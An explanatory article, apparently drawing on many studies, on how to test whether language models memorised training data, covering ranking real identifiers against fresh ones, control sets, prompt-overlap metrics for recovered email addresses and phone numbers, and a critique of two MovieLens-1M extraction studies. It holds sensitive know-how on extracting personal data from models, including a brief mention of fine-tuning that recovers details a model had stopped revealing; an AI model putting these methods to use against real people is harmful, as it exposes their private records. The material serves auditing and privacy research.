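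Supplying the first 11 characters of the ID along with the review makes the probe easier. If the IDs follow the base64 pattern, this still leaves 2^62 possible endings, about 4.6 × 10^18, so a correct answer would be almost as convincing as reproducing the whole ID.

### Ranking real identifiers against fresh ones

A model may have stored too little of a string to reproduce it, but enough to assign it a slightly higher probability than other strings of the same kind. *Natural Identifiers for Privacy and Data Audits in Large Language Models* (Rossi, Marek and colleagues, 2026) uses this difference to test whether a model was trained on a dataset. A *natural identifier* is a random string that already appears in real data, such as a hash, a shortened web address or a cryptocurrency wallet address. Anyone who knows the rule that produced it can generate any number of new ones. These make very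 good controls, because each was as likely as the real string to appear in the dataset.

In the paper's notation, a rule W turns a random input z into an identifier v = W(z). Suppose the dataset contains m real identifiers. For the i-th, written v̂_i, the tester generates c − 1 fresh ones and forms a set of c candidates:

```
V_i = { v̂_i } ∪ { c − 1 fresh identifiers }
```

The tester then ranks the candidates by how strongly the model's output suggests it was trained on each one. If the model was never trained on the dataset, the real identifier is equally likely to take any rank from 1 to c. If real identifiers rank near the top more often than chance would predict, the model was probably trained on them.

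Rossi and colleagues generated 127 random alternatives to each real string and left the surrounding text unchanged. For example, one real string was the name of an image file on a web page about children's parties, and its controls were the same passage with other random file names. They scored each passage by the model's *loss*, the average surprisal of its tokens, and by several related measures, which a classifier combined into one ranking. They used a Kolmogorov-Smirnov test to check whether the real strings' ranks were evenly spread. The test's *p-value* is the probability of ranks at least this uneven if the model had never seen the strings. They took a value below 0.01 as evidence that the model had been trained on them.

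They ran the test on open models whose training data is public, so that they could check the answers. The Pythia models were trained on a collection called the Pile, and OLMo 7B on one called Dolma. Most tests used 100 real identifiers. These are the p-values:

| Model | Parts of the training data | Data not used in training |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia 2.8B | 0.0001 for all eight | 0.9632 (GitHub), 0.0660 (whole Pile) |
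| Pythia 6.9B | 0.0001 to 0.0002 | 0.6139 (GitHub), 0.0811 (whole Pile) |
| Pythia 12B | 0.0001 to 0.0031 | 0.8182 (GitHub), 0.2847 (whole Pile) |
| OLMo 7B | 0.0001 to 0.0003 | 0.8961 (mathematical text) |

The test flagged all 31 samples of training data and none of the seven other samples. This is encouraging, but seven samples are too few to confirm that false alarms happen only once in 100 tests.

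The signal from a single string was much weaker. With Pythia 12B, ranking by loss gave an AUC of 72% on GitHub strings but only 50.3%, barely above chance, on strings from the Stack Exchange question-and-answer sites. With OLMo, no single measure reached 52% on any part of the training data. The classifier must have used a pattern across the measures that doesn't appear in any one of them, which makes the OLMo results harder to explain than the GitHub ones.

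The method also needs enough random strings. Rossi and colleagues found 13,182 in the Pile's GitHub text but only 85 in its Wikipedia text. They did not test Yelp IDs, but these seem suitable. If Yelp IDs do encode 128 bits, they are as random as MD5 hashes, which the study did test. When the researchers trained a small model on 100 strings of each type, MD5 hashes gave the weakest result, although it was still highly significant.

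The fresh strings must follow the rule exactly. Rossi and colleagues deliberately got the capitalisation wrong in one set of controls, and the test returned a p-value of about 10^−54 for strings the model had never seen. It would be easy to make a similar mistake with Yelp IDs by choosing all 22 characters at random. About 15 in 16 of the controls would then end in a character that real IDs don't seem to use, and a model that had learned the format from other Yelp IDs could pick out the real ones.

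A smaller version of the test is easy to calculate. Suppose a researcher takes 20 real Yelp IDs and generates nine fresh ones for each, so m = 20 and c = 10. By chance, each real ID has a 1 in 10 probability of coming first, so the researcher should expect two first places. The probability of k or more is

```
P(X ≥ k) = Σ (j = k to 20)  C(20, j) × 0.1^j × 0.9^(20 − j)
```

C(20, j) is the number of ways to choose j of the 20 IDs. The probability is 0.043 for five or more first places, 0.011 for six or more and 0.002 for seven or more. Seven would be strong evidence that the model was trained on text containing these IDs.

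Counting only first places discards some information. If all 20 real IDs ranked in the top five of ten but none came first, the count would be zero, even though the probability of all 20 landing in the top half by chance is about one in a million. Rossi and colleagues use all the ranks when they test for training data, and count top places only in a separate audit of privacy guarantees.

The made-up review dataset has no random IDs. A fresh string such as U07352 would be another user's real ID, and the model might have seen it too. The researcher could vary something else, as Rossi and colleagues did with GSM8K, a set of school maths problems. They changed the numbers in each problem and its solution, so a girl who sold clips to 48 friends in the original sold them to 46 in the altered version. After they trained a small Pythia model on 100 of these problems, the test gave a p-value of 1.6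 × 10^−6. In the kettle review, the minutes and seconds of the timestamp are close to random, so the researcher could generate other times within the same hour.

The main obstacle is getting the probabilities needed to calculate the loss. The tester needs one for every token in a passage that the tester supplies. Anyone can get these from a model with open weights, but providers of closed models have generally returned, at most, probabilities for the tokens the model writes. Outsiders therefore usually can't run the test on closed models, and Rossi and colleagues tested only open ones. Providers' terms change, so a tester may want to check what a particular provider offers now.

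If the model returns only text, the researcher can turn the ranking into a multiple-choice question by showing a review with ten candidate IDs in random order and asking which one belongs to it. The calculation for 20 IDs applies unchanged. Unlike asking the model to pick a real review from among paraphrases, this doesn't favour more capable models, because they are no better at telling a real random string from a newly generated one. It would probably miss more memorisation than the full test, since a slight difference in loss may not change which answer the model picks.

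## When a correct answer shows recall

If a model writes out a 22-character Yelp ID correctly, there is little to argue about. Most probes ask for something more ordinary, such as a product, a name or a phone number, and a model can get those right in several ways. Suppose the researcher asks which product U04417 reviewed, and the model answers that it was the Kestrel kettle. To conclude that the model recalls the review dataset, the researcher needs four premises:

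1. The answer matches the record.
2. The model could not have guessed it.
3. The prompt did not give it away.
4. The answer did not come from a web search or from another source that contains the same fact.

Any one of these can fail while the other three hold.

### Real values in the wrong place

A model can produce a real value and attach it to the wrong record. *El extraño caso del hombre* (Pérez Colomé, 2026) reports on a man who gets calls from customers of cosmetic clinics and online pharmacies because Gemini and ChatGPT gave out his phone number by mistake. The number would count as a hit if a tester only checked whether it appears in a list of real numbers, but as a miss if the tester checked it against the clinic's own entry. Someone studying privacy may want the first count, since the man gets the calls either way, but a researcher who wants to know whether a model connects users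 with their reviews needs the second.

Models can invent personal details as convincingly as they invent table rows. *On the Privacy of LLMs* (2026) therefore checked its models' output against 86,689 email addresses and 27,262 phone numbers from the Enron corpus, a public collection of about half a million emails from a collapsed energy company.

### Guesses and inferences

The chance of a lucky answer depends on how many answers are plausible. Zhang, Das and colleagues (2024), in *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained*, give a rough bound on the chance that a model produces a text it never saw in training:

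```
false positive rate ≲ |P| / |U|
```

The chance of a lucky match depends on how many prompts the tester tries and how many answers are plausible. If the prompt gives the date and hour of a kettle review, 3,600 combinations of minute and second remain, so a tester who tries 20 wordings has at most about a 0.6% chance of a lucky match. A star rating has only five possible answers, so even a single prompt gives a 20% chance.

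The bound assumes that the plausible answers are about equally likely, which is rarely true of ratings. If 60% of the reviews give five stars, a model that always answers "5" is right 60% of the time. For free text, the usual advice is to look for a match of about 50 hard-to-predict tokens in response to a short or unrelated prompt. The kettle review is much shorter, so several matches like it would be more convincing than one.

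A model can also work out an answer from related facts. In the earlier version of their study, Bordt and colleagues allowed for this by comparing the models' first-token scores with the best of three predictors: always guessing the most common value, logistic regression and boosted decision trees. These predictors can use only patterns within the table, but a language model can also use outside knowledge.

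In *Pre-Trained Language Models as Zero-Shot Tools for Social Science Research*, Dasanaike (2026) had language models infer American voters' race from their names and places of residence. North Carolina publishes its voter file, including race, as a free download, so a model could have memorised the answers. Gemini 3.0 Flash was right for 82.0% of 2,000 North Carolina voters. Dasanaike then shuffled the first names and surnames within each racial group to create people who appear in none of the voter files, so the model could not have recalled their records. Its accuracy on these names was 84.5%. In Florida, accuracy was 83.2% for the real names and 84.2% for the shuffled ones.

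The model evidently inferred most of its answers from the names themselves. Shuffling may make the task slightly easier, because people with an untypical first name for their group often have an untypical surname too, and shuffling separates the two. A second test compared 400 voters who first registered in 2025, after the model's training data ended, with 400 who had registered by 2010. Accuracy was 81.8% for the 2025 group and 84.5% for the earlier group. That gap is about one standard error, but with samples this small, recall could add as much as 8 points to the earlier group's score and the test might not detect it.

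Another way to allow for inference is to have a different model guess. *CLIOPATRA* (2026), which tests an attack that extracts a user's illness, gives Claude Sonnet 4.5 the public information about the user and counts only the attack's improvement over Claude's guess. Claude's guesses improved by 14% when the researchers added worked examples to its prompt, so a weak baseline can make an attack look better than it is. In a memorisation check, the second model may also have been trained on the dataset, so its correct guesses may be recall too.

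### The same fact from another source

Search is the easiest source of a correct answer to rule out. *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents* (2026) found that agents could retrieve from the web the answers to nearly a quarter of the questions in MedMCQA, a medical benchmark. It recommends running agents in an isolated environment and logging their queries and the pages they visit. The logs would also let a reader confirm that search was off.

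It is much harder to rule out that the model learnt the fact from another text. Zhang, Das and colleagues imagine that J. K. Rowling had drawn her hero's name at random from a list that also included "Leo Osborne". A model trained on encyclopedia articles and fan pages, but on none of the novels, would still give "Harry Potter" a higher probability than "Leo Osborne" in a passage from the book. Similarly, U04417 might have told the parrot story on a blog, or the training data might have included the review from the shop's own page.

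A model can learn even a random string from several sources, as with the Yelp IDs copied to GitHub. The files of BIG-bench, a large collection of test tasks for language models, contain a *canary*, a unique string that developers can use to filter the files out of training data. *Reasons to care about Canary Strings* reports that Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 can reproduce it. But the string also appears in other benchmarks and in blog posts about evaluation, so the models could have learned it without training on BIG-bench itself.

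Long exact matches raise a similar difficulty. In *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On*, Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2025) trained models from scratch and collected 50-token sequences that the models could complete exactly when given the first half. They then deleted those sequences from the training data and trained new models, which still completed about 40% of them. In many cases a near-duplicate was still in the data. Other sequences overlapped with the remaining text in shorter pieces, or followed a predictable pattern such as counting. When Liu and colleagues also deleted partial matches, the figure fell to about 1%. So an exact match of this length usually means that the model was trained on something very close to the text, though perhaps not in the file the tester is checking.

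A researcher can connect an answer to the dataset by asking for something that only the dataset contains, such as the next row in the file or an error its makers introduced. Searching public web crawls for the text can also help. *Alignment Whack-a-Mole* (2026) searched two large crawls for book passages that fine-tuned closed models had reproduced. Most of the passages were missing, but nearly all the books were in known collections of complete books. This is good circumstantial evidence that the developers trained on whole books, although their web data may differ from the public crawls.

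### Building control sets

The ideal control is the same model without the data. *A Prior-Aware Metric for Efficiently Distinguishing Memorization from Generalization* (2026) restates an existing definition, *counterfactual memorisation*:

```
mem(x) =   average accuracy on x of models trained with x
         − average accuracy on x of models trained without x
```

Zhang, Das and colleagues argue that most membership tests on closed models have no reliable false positive rate, because outsiders cannot retrain the models. They make exceptions for random strings planted in the data, statistical watermarks, and long, unpredictable passages that the model reproduces. For other tests, a control set is an imperfect substitute for retraining, but matches are hard to interpret without one. Silvestri and colleagues object that existing memorisation tests for tables lack a criterion for when a result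 implies contamination.

Different rival explanations call for different controls:

| Rival explanation | Control | Result that would favour recall |
|---|---|---|
| The model gives common values | Score each answer against another user's record | Far more matches with the right record |
| The prompt contains part of the answer | Group the results by how much it contains | Hits continue when it contains little |
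| The model infers the answer from related facts | Use invented or never-published records with similar clues | Higher accuracy on the published records |
| The model learnt the fact elsewhere | Ask for details that only the dataset contains | Correct answers to those too |

**Invented identifiers.** An invented user has no true record, so no answer can be right, but asking about one shows how readily the model makes things up. If it describes a review for 90 of 100 real IDs and 88 of 100 invented ones, the fact that it answers is not evidence of recall. Like the fresh Yelp IDs, the invented ones must have the right format and belong to nobody. *When the Text Is Silent* (2026) screened its invented names against Wikidata, a public database, to exclude notable people, but acknowledges that some may match private individuals. The same approach works for comparing famous names with invented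 ones. Recombining real records, as Dasanaike did with voters' names, produces invented people but still leaves a right answer to score.

**Never-published records** have true answers that the model cannot have learnt from the dataset. *Extracting Training Data from Diffusion Language Models via Infilling* (2026) fine-tuned an open model, LLaDA-8B, on some of the Enron emails, then tested it on those emails and on others left out of the fine-tuning. Depending on which part of the text the researchers hid, the model recovered between 1.95% and 6.33% of the email addresses in the training emails, but at most 0.12% of the addresses in the other emails. Both groups came from the same corpus, so guessing would presumably have worked about equally well on each.

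Outsiders rarely have such well-matched records for a closed model. They can instead use reviews posted after its training data ended, but these, like the newer O'Reilly books, can differ from earlier ones in topic and vocabulary. Zhang, Das and colleagues add that a developer's stated cut-off date can be inaccurate. A dataset's owner can avoid both problems by setting aside a random tenth of the records before release and never publishing them.

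A researcher can check whether correct answers show recall by also scoring them against other users' records, which needs no new data or prompts. Suppose the researcher asks the model for the last product that each of 100 users reviewed, and 12 answers are right. The researcher then shuffles the true records among the users and scores the same answers again. If 11 still match, the check has found almost no evidence of recall.

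The reason is easy to see in the answers. The model named the kettle for 50 users and a popular toaster for 40, and its other ten answers were products that nobody in the sample had reviewed last. The kettle was the last product for 14% of the users and the toaster for 10%. The share of matches to expect from shuffled records is

```
g = Σ (share of answers naming v) × (share of records containing v)
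  = 0.50 × 0.14 + 0.40 × 0.10
  = 0.11
```

where v runs over the products. If the model recalls a fraction r of the records and guesses the rest at this rate, its hit rate is h = r + (1 − r)g, which gives

```
r = (h − g) / (1 − g) = (0.12 − 0.11) / (1 − 0.11) ≈ 0.011
```

A score of 12 out of 100 here suggests that the model recalls about one user in 100, but a model with no recall would get 12 or more right about 40% of the time. Because the sample is small, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 7% to 20%, so the result would also fit a model that recalls nearly ten of the records. A single shuffle can also give a lucky score, so it is better to shuffle the records a thousand times and count how often the score reaches 12. If the 12 correct answers had been exact timestamps, the shuffled records would almost certainly have produced no matches, and the same score would be strong evidence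 of recall.

Shuffling records does not remove the effect of clues about the particular person. Dasanaike's samples had equal numbers of voters from four racial groups, so any set of answers would match shuffled records about 25% of the time. Compared with that baseline, Gemini's 82.0% would look like a lot of recall, although Gemini did just as well on people who don't exist. Researchers can reduce this problem by swapping records only between similar people, such as users who share a first name or who reviewed the same products. The published coverage figures for MovieLens users don't include even the simple shuffled baseline.

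### When the prompt contains the answer

Email addresses are the clearest example of how a prompt can give an answer away, because so many of them consist of a name and a common provider. Luo, Chen and colleagues (2026) measured this effect in *Do LLMs Really Memorize Personally Identifiable Information?*, testing three open models (560 million to 13 billion parameters) in 32 languages. The models' training corpus, mC4, is public, so the researchers could collect names, email addresses and phone numbers directly from it.

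They define the overlap between a prompt p and a target s as

```
c(s, p) = LCS(ν(s), ν(p)) / |ν(s)|
```

Here ν converts text to lower case and removes everything except letters and digits, and LCS is the length of the longest unbroken run of characters that the two strings share. An overlap of 1 means the prompt contains the whole target. For an email address, they calculate one overlap for the part before the @ and another for the domain without its ending, then average them, weighted by length.

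If the prompt is "The email of Marta Quill is" and the address is marta.quill@gmail.com, the prompt contains all ten letters of "martaquill" and, in the word "email", four of the five letters of "gmail". The overlap is (10 × 1 + 5 × 0.8) / 15, or 0.93. For the address mq1987@gmail.com, the overlap would be 0.45, most of it from the domain.

The *cue-resistant* hit rate counts exact hits only among records whose overlap is below a threshold τ:

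```
HR(τ) = hits with c(s, p) < τ  /  all records with c(s, p) < τ
```

In the main test, the prompt was the 100 tokens that came before the email address or phone number in the training text. The 13-billion-parameter model completed 527 of the email addresses (1.08%). The mean overlap was 0.90 for the addresses it completed and 0.50 for those it missed, and it completed almost none with an overlap below 0.5. It completed 0.23% of the phone numbers, with a mean overlap of 0.85 for hits and 0.18 for misses. Many of those prompts already contained a fax number or extension that differed from the target by only a digit or two.

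The same model produced 172 correct addresses, a rate of 0.06%, from prompts that gave only a name, or a name and a phone number. Of these, 143 were Gmail addresses, most of them based on some version of the person's name. Only three of the 172 were also among the addresses the model completed from their original context.

High overlap among the hits doesn't rule out memorisation, since a familiar name might help a model retrieve a stored address. Luo and colleagues therefore repeated the test on 16,826 records that were not in the training data. At every level of overlap, the hit rate was almost the same as for the training records. This is the study's most persuasive evidence, because a model that was mainly retrieving stored addresses should have done clearly better on the training records.

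*Sleeping Secrets* (2026) supports the same conclusion. It used fine-tuning to recover personal details that a model had stopped revealing. This worked for most pairs of names and matching email addresses but for hardly any pairs of random strings.

A low threshold excludes real recall along with guesses, because a memorised marta.quill@gmail.com looks the same as a guessed one. Low overlap also does not guarantee that the prompt gave no clue, because the formula detects only shared characters. A prompt that mentions "the national railway" may suggest the right domain without containing any of it.

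A few hits also had low overlap. For the 13-billion-parameter model, the detailed results include an email address in Belarusian with an overlap of 0.00 and a phone number in English with an overlap of 0.20. Either could be a contact detail that appears on thousands of pages, but they are better candidates for recall than the hundreds of name-based addresses.

### Larger models and evidence of real recall

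Anyone can apply the overlap formula to a closed model, since it needs only the prompt and the true record. But the hit rates may not apply to today's closed models, which have far more than 13 billion parameters and learn from different data. Larger models also tend to memorise more from repeated data. Repeating the comparison with unseen records would also require personal data that the researcher knows the developer never had.

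There is good evidence of real recall even in models of similar size. *Beyond Single-Turn Privacy* (2026) examined phone numbers that GPT-J-6B and two Pythia models produced in conversation, excluding any already in the model's input. Depending on the model, 20.8% to 40.7% of the remaining numbers were in the study's reference set of real ones. The study calculated that a guesser who took the first six digits from the model's answer and chose the last four at random would succeed only 4.1% to 6.9% of the time. For Enron email addresses, the models' rates were 37.2% to 43.3%, against 2.5% to 3.8% for guessing.

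This is compatible with Luo and colleagues' test of GPT-J on Enron, in which prompts containing only a person's name produced the right address 0.21% of the time. They counted only the address belonging to the person in the prompt, while the other study counted any real address or number. A model could store many real phone numbers and still rarely connect one with its owner.

For closed models, the clearest evidence comes from books. *Extracting books from production language models* (2026) obtained nearly complete copies of two novels from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which no cue in a prompt could explain. Ordinary reviews are copied far less often, so the result is only weak evidence about them. Still, it means that a researcher who gets several low-overlap hits from such a model should not dismiss them just because a 13-billion-parameter model produced almost none.

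## The MovieLens-1M studies and their disagreement about users

Two studies have tried to extract MovieLens-1M from language models. Both found that models can recall part of its film list, but their results for its users differ. The first reports that even small models recall more than one user profile in ten, while the second recovered almost none from models of the same size. The gap is more puzzling because the studies share three authors.

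### Nine models and three kinds of record

Di Palma and colleagues presented the first study at the SIGIR conference in July 2025. They used the lookup prompt at temperature 0 on three closed models from OpenAI and six open-weight Llama models from Meta. Newer models have since replaced all nine. The first three columns of figures show coverage, and the last shows how often a model's top film recommendation was right.

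| Model | Films (3,883) | Users (6,040) | Ratings (1 million) | Top recommendation right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 80.76% | 16.52% | 9.37% | 27.96% |
| GPT-4o mini | 8.47% | 13.34% | 7.17% | 3.16% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 60.47% | 17.38% | 8.92% | 22.98% |
| Llama-3.3 70B | 7.65% | 5.84% | 2.08% | 22.93% |
| Llama-3.2 3B | 2.68% | 13.26% | 6.22% | 4.21% |
| Llama-3.2 1B | 1.93% | 10.98% | 6.49% | 2.22% |
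| Llama-3.1 405B | 15.09% | 15.30% | 8.32% | 19.75% |
| Llama-3.1 70B | 8.01% | 15.81% | 6.83% | 13.02% |
| Llama-3.1 8B | 3.71% | 13.59% | 3.82% | 6.87% |

GPT-4o gave the right title for about 3,136 film IDs, and GPT-4o mini for about 329. Among the Llama-3.1 models, the number of films named correctly roughly doubled with each step up in size. Di Palma and colleagues conclude that all nine models probably had MovieLens-1M in their training data.

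That is plausible because GroupLens released the dataset in February 2003, and copies exist outside its own site even though the licence forbids redistribution without permission. One copy is on a course website, under the title *MovieLens Data Set*.

The paper's text gives GPT-3.5 Turbo's rating coverage as 8.02%, but its table gives 8.92%. The text also gives Llama-3.1 8B an average coverage of 5.82% across the three kinds of record, but the figures in the table average 7.04%. The GLoSS paper relied on the 5.82% figure.

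### Popular and rarely rated films

Di Palma and colleagues also compared films by how many ratings they have:

| Model | Most-rated fifth | Middle fifth | Least-rated fifth |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 89.06% | 86.68% | 63.97% |
| GPT-4o mini | 13.48% | 9.49% | 2.29% |
| Llama-3.1 405B | 19.79% | 18.00% | 6.34% |
| Llama-3.1 8B | 4.99% | 4.50% | 3.86% |

They attribute the gradient to popular films being overrepresented in the training data. The film file lists each film only once, so it can't be the reason, but tutorials often join it to the ratings, which repeats a film's number and title once for every rating. Web pages that list only a few films probably also favour famous ones. A familiar title may also be easier for a model to reproduce exactly, even if the film's number appeared in training as often as an obscure film's.

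For GPT-4o, most of the drop occurs in the fifth of films with the fewest ratings. A researcher who tested only well-known films would overestimate the model's coverage of the whole list by about eight percentage points.

### The link with recommendation accuracy

Di Palma and colleagues tested whether memorisation goes with better recommendations by holding back 20% of the ratings. They gave each model a user's ID and the user's remaining films, named the dataset, and asked for a ranked list of 50 recommendations. GPT-4o's top recommendation was one of the held-back films for 27.96% of users, compared with 4.06% for the best conventional recommender, which learns only from the ratings.

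Within each model family, the models that had memorised more of MovieLens-1M generally gave better recommendations. Di Palma and colleagues warn that memorisation may therefore be inflating the recommendation scores. But this is a correlation across nine models, and a more capable model might be better at both recall and recommendation without one causing the other.

The pattern across all nine models also doesn't quite fit their explanation. Memorised ratings should help most, because the held-back answers are ratings. But the rank correlation with recommendation accuracy is highest for film coverage, at 0.77, where 1 would mean identical rankings. It is 0.60 for user coverage and only 0.45 for rating coverage, a value that could easily arise by chance with so few models.

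Llama-3.3 70B is the clearest exception, because it had the lowest coverage of users and ratings of all nine models but was the best recommender among the Llamas. Controlled experiments give better evidence about cause, such as the one in which Zhang and colleagues deliberately trained a model on MovieLens data.

The conventional recommenders' scores also look too low. In the dataset, 3,428 users, or 57%, rated *American Beauty*, more than rated any other film. If the researchers held back ratings at random, recommending it to everyone would succeed for about 11% of users, yet their baseline that recommends popular films scored 2.12%. The language models' advantage may therefore be much smaller than it appears in the table.

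### An automatic search for better prompts

Colacicco and colleagues tested whether better prompts would recover more of the dataset from two Llama models, with 1 and 3 billion parameters. They presented the study at a workshop in November 2025 and put it online in January 2026.

The researchers had a language model write 100 candidate prompts from five solved examples, then scored each prompt by exact match on a sample of the dataset. They then had the model write improved versions of the best prompts. They repeated this process at six temperatures from 0.1 to 2.0.

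Film recall rose to 18.1% for the 1B model and 26% for the 3B model, nine to ten times the recall from the handwritten prompt. The best temperatures were 0.9 and 0.7, and at 2.0 recall fell to about 1% or less. Prompts with short, direct instructions and explicit examples worked best, while asking for "similar movies" made the models more likely to fabricate answers.

These scores may be somewhat too high, because the best of many prompts is likely to have scored well partly by luck, and the paper doesn't mention retesting it on a separate sample. It doesn't give the sample size either. With a sample of 50 films, for example, 100 prompts that each had a true recall rate of 10% would produce a best score of around 20%. But luck would be unlikely to turn 2% into 18% unless the sample was very small. The first study's film figures are therefore best read as minimums, at least for the small models.

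The search's recall for users and ratings stayed below 0.1% for both models at every temperature. Adversarial prompts, which try to get round a model's safeguards, did not help. Colacicco and colleagues print the earlier figures directly beneath their own, including 10.98% and 13.26% for users, but do not explain the difference.

### Looking inside the model

The same study also tested the 1B model's *activations*, the intermediate values it computes while reading a text. The researchers wrote true statements, such as "The movie Toy Story is in MovieLens-1M", and false ones about invented titles, such as "Storymanji". They used contrast-consistent search, which looks, without labels, for a pattern in the activations that separates true statements from false ones. The method relies on the fact that a statement and its negation cannot both be true.

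The researchers fitted the method on 80% of the statements and tested it on the rest. They measured balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracies on true and false statements, on which guessing scores 0.5. The basic method scored 0.92 on film titles, 0.51 on users and 0.53 on ratings. A refined version scored 0.94, 0.52 and 0.51, respectively.

The film scores are weak evidence of memorisation, as Colacicco and colleagues acknowledge. A model can reject "Storymanji" as a film title without having memorised any of MovieLens. Real films that are missing from the dataset would make better controls.

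The user scores are less informative than they look. Suppose the 1B model had memorised 10.98% of the profiles, as the first study reports, and the method labelled only those as true. It would be right on 10.98% of the true statements and all of the false ones:

```
balanced accuracy = (0.1098 + 1) / 2 ≈ 0.555
```

Even perfect recognition of those profiles would therefore score only about 0.55. Scores of 0.51 and 0.52 are some evidence against the first study's figure, but they don't rule it out, because the method may detect only some of what the model has memorised.

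### Possible reasons for the conflict over users

Tokenisation, which Colacicco and colleagues blame for their low user scores, can't explain why the two studies disagree about users, because the same models would split the records into tokens in the same way in both.

A small sample is not a good explanation either. If the 3B model recalled 13.26% of users, the chance of finding none in a sample of 50 would be about 1 in 1,200.

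The prompts may explain the disagreement, since the automatic search may never have produced a prompt like the handwritten one. Still, it would be odd for the search to improve recall of films so much while losing nearly all recall of users. Colacicco and colleagues do not report running the original prompt in their setup, which would have been the obvious check.

The other likely explanation is the scoring. According to the first paper, a user counted as recalled only if the sex, age band, occupation and postcode all matched. A model that knows nothing about individual users could still score by repeating one common profile, but the user file limits how well this can work:

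| Fields that must match | Highest possible score from repeating one profile |
|---|---|
| Sex and age band | about 25% (men aged 25 to 34) |
| Sex, age band and occupation | 12.6% |
| All four, including postcode | about 0.3% |

The second limit comes from the largest occupation group, the 759 college and graduate students, because no single profile can match more people than that. The third comes from the most common postcode, which about 20 users share. Giving different answers for different users would not raise the expected score unless the user numbers gave information about the users.

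If all four fields had to match, guessing cannot explain the first study's results, and Llama-3.2 1B would have memorised hundreds of complete profiles. Even if the postcode did not have to match, seven of the nine models scored above the limit for guessing. If only sex and age had to match, all nine did worse than a model that always answered "male, 25 to 34".

The public code leaves some doubt about which matching rule the first study used. According to its description, the study's software, sisinflab's *LLM-MemoryInspector*, compares answers with the original data "using similarity metrics" and flags potential cases of memorisation. The description does not give a threshold or explain whether the published coverage figures came from this step. Colacicco and colleagues, however, describe the function they took from the first study as an exact match.

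Approximate matching would make a big difference, because user records look so alike. Here is an invented user, followed by a guess that gets the occupation and postcode wrong:

```
record    7012::M::25::7::60614
guess     7012::M::25::4::94110
```

These 21-character lines have a Levenshtein distance of five, so they are 76% similar. Part of that similarity comes from the user number, which is already in the prompt.

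The first study's results also give some reason to doubt its user figures. It reports that Llama-3.2 1B recalled about 663 complete user profiles but only 75 film titles, although film titles appear far more often on the web. Film coverage varied by a factor of 42 across the nine models, while eight of them had user coverage between 11% and 17%. Giving credit for partial matches could produce such similar user scores.

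This evidence is circumstantial. Llama-3.3 70B scored only 5.84% on users, which does not fit a guessing rate shared across models, though it may have answered "Unknown" more often. The paper does not report how often each model gave that answer.

Neither study reports a control set for its extraction tests, and a shuffled baseline would have helped whichever rule applied.

The published evidence does not settle which user figures are right. Meta has published the weights of the small Llama models, so anyone could check with little compute by running both studies' prompts on all 6,040 users, publishing the raw answers and counting the correct postcodes separately. If the 1B model gave the right postcode for 11% of users, that would be overwhelming evidence of recall. If it did so for well under 1%, the original scoring would probably be at fault.

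### The rating figures

The two studies also disagree about ratings, where the scoring rule matters even more. The first paper defines a memorised rating as the next one in the user's list and reports checking for exact pairs of user and film numbers. If only the next film counts, guessing should rarely succeed.

If any film the user has rated counts as a match, guessing correctly is easy. The average user rated 166 of the 3,706 films that have ratings, so a film picked at random would match 4.5% of the time. Always answering *American Beauty* would match 57% of users. Under that rule, coverage between 2% and 9% would not be evidence of recall.

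As printed, the prompt ends with the user's number and doesn't include a film to show which rating should come next. If every prompt for a user were identical, the model would give the same answer each time at temperature 0. It could then recover at most one rating per user, or 0.6% of the million ratings, but all nine models scored higher than that.

The real prompts presumably varied, perhaps by using the user's previous ratings as the worked examples, as the paper's definition implies. If they did not vary, the scoring must have counted something other than distinct ratings.

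### What GPT-4o's film result shows

The film result is much harder to dispute. A film's number gives hardly any clue to its title, so GPT-4o could not have got 3,136 titles right by guessing. It had clearly learnt how MovieLens numbers its films, but it may not have learnt this from MovieLens-1M.

GroupLens says that the film numbers in its ten-million-rating release are the real MovieLens IDs. According to the documentation for its 32-million-rating release, from 2023, the same numbers appear in the MovieLens website's URLs, where *Toy Story* is film 1. *Toy Story* is also film 1 in MovieLens-1M, so GPT-4o could have learnt the numbers from a later release, the website or a page that quotes either.

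An older GroupLens release, with 100,000 ratings from 1997 and 1998, is an exception because it has its own film numbering. Film 2 is *GoldenEye* in that release and *Jumanji* in MovieLens-1M.

User profiles would be more specific evidence that a model had learnt from MovieLens-1M, because the 10-million-rating and 32-million-rating releases contain no demographic details and the 100,000-rating release covers only 943 users. If a model could recall thousands of profiles under their MovieLens-1M numbers, it must have learnt them from that dataset or a copy of it. The disputed user figures therefore matter more here than GPT-4o's much higher film score.

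Genres could help identify the release. MovieLens-1M lists *Toy Story* under Animation, Children's and Comedy, and later releases add Adventure and Fantasy. The first study required only the number and title to match, so its coverage figures cannot be used to tell the releases apart.

Unused film numbers could serve as controls. GroupLens explains that the numbers in MovieLens-1M run up to 3,952, but that duplicates and test entries left some without a film. With 3,883 films in the file, 69 numbers are unused. (Colacicco and colleagues give the number of films as 3,952, apparently mistaking the highest number for the total.)

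Asking about these numbers, like asking about invented users, tests only how readily a model makes up answers. If the model replies "Unknown" to all 69, it probably invents titles for fewer than about 4% of such numbers. The researcher should leave out any number that a later release or the website has assigned to a film.

Asking about film numbers above 3,952 would test more directly which release a model learnt. In the later releases, film 4993 is the first *Lord of the Rings* film, which came out in 2001, after the MovieLens-1M users had joined. If a model acting as MovieLens-1M gives that title instead of "Unknown", it must have learnt at least some of the numbering elsewhere.

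## Names, email addresses and other personal records

Unlike a MovieLens user number, a person's name gives a model something to guess from, because it usually suggests a sex and often a country and a language. Suppose the review dataset included reviewers' names and home towns, and the researcher asked a model about a reviewer called Marta Quill. The model could write a believable profile even if none of her reviews were in its training data, and parts of the profile would probably be true.

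Staufer, Morehouse and colleagues (2026) point out in *Human-Centred LLM Privacy Audits* that many people share a name or have one like a celebrity's, so a model may give an ordinary person someone else's details. If it names the wrong town for Marta Quill, it may have correctly recalled where another Marta Quill lives. The researcher could ask about "Marta Quill from Leeds", but the extra detail gives the model more to guess from and can push it towards stereotypes.

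People can run this check on themselves because they know their own name and birthday, whereas few reviewers know the number that identifies them in a dataset. They also know which of their details have never been online, and can use those as controls.

### The Enron email test

In an early test of closed models on personal records, Wang, Chen and colleagues (*DecodingTrust*, 2023) checked whether the March 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had memorised email addresses from the Enron emails. They did not know whether OpenAI had trained on these emails, but thought it likely because the emails are part of the Pile. They tested about 3,300 pairs of names and email addresses, leaving out addresses at Enron itself, which follow the pattern firstname.lastname@enron.com and would have been easy to guess.

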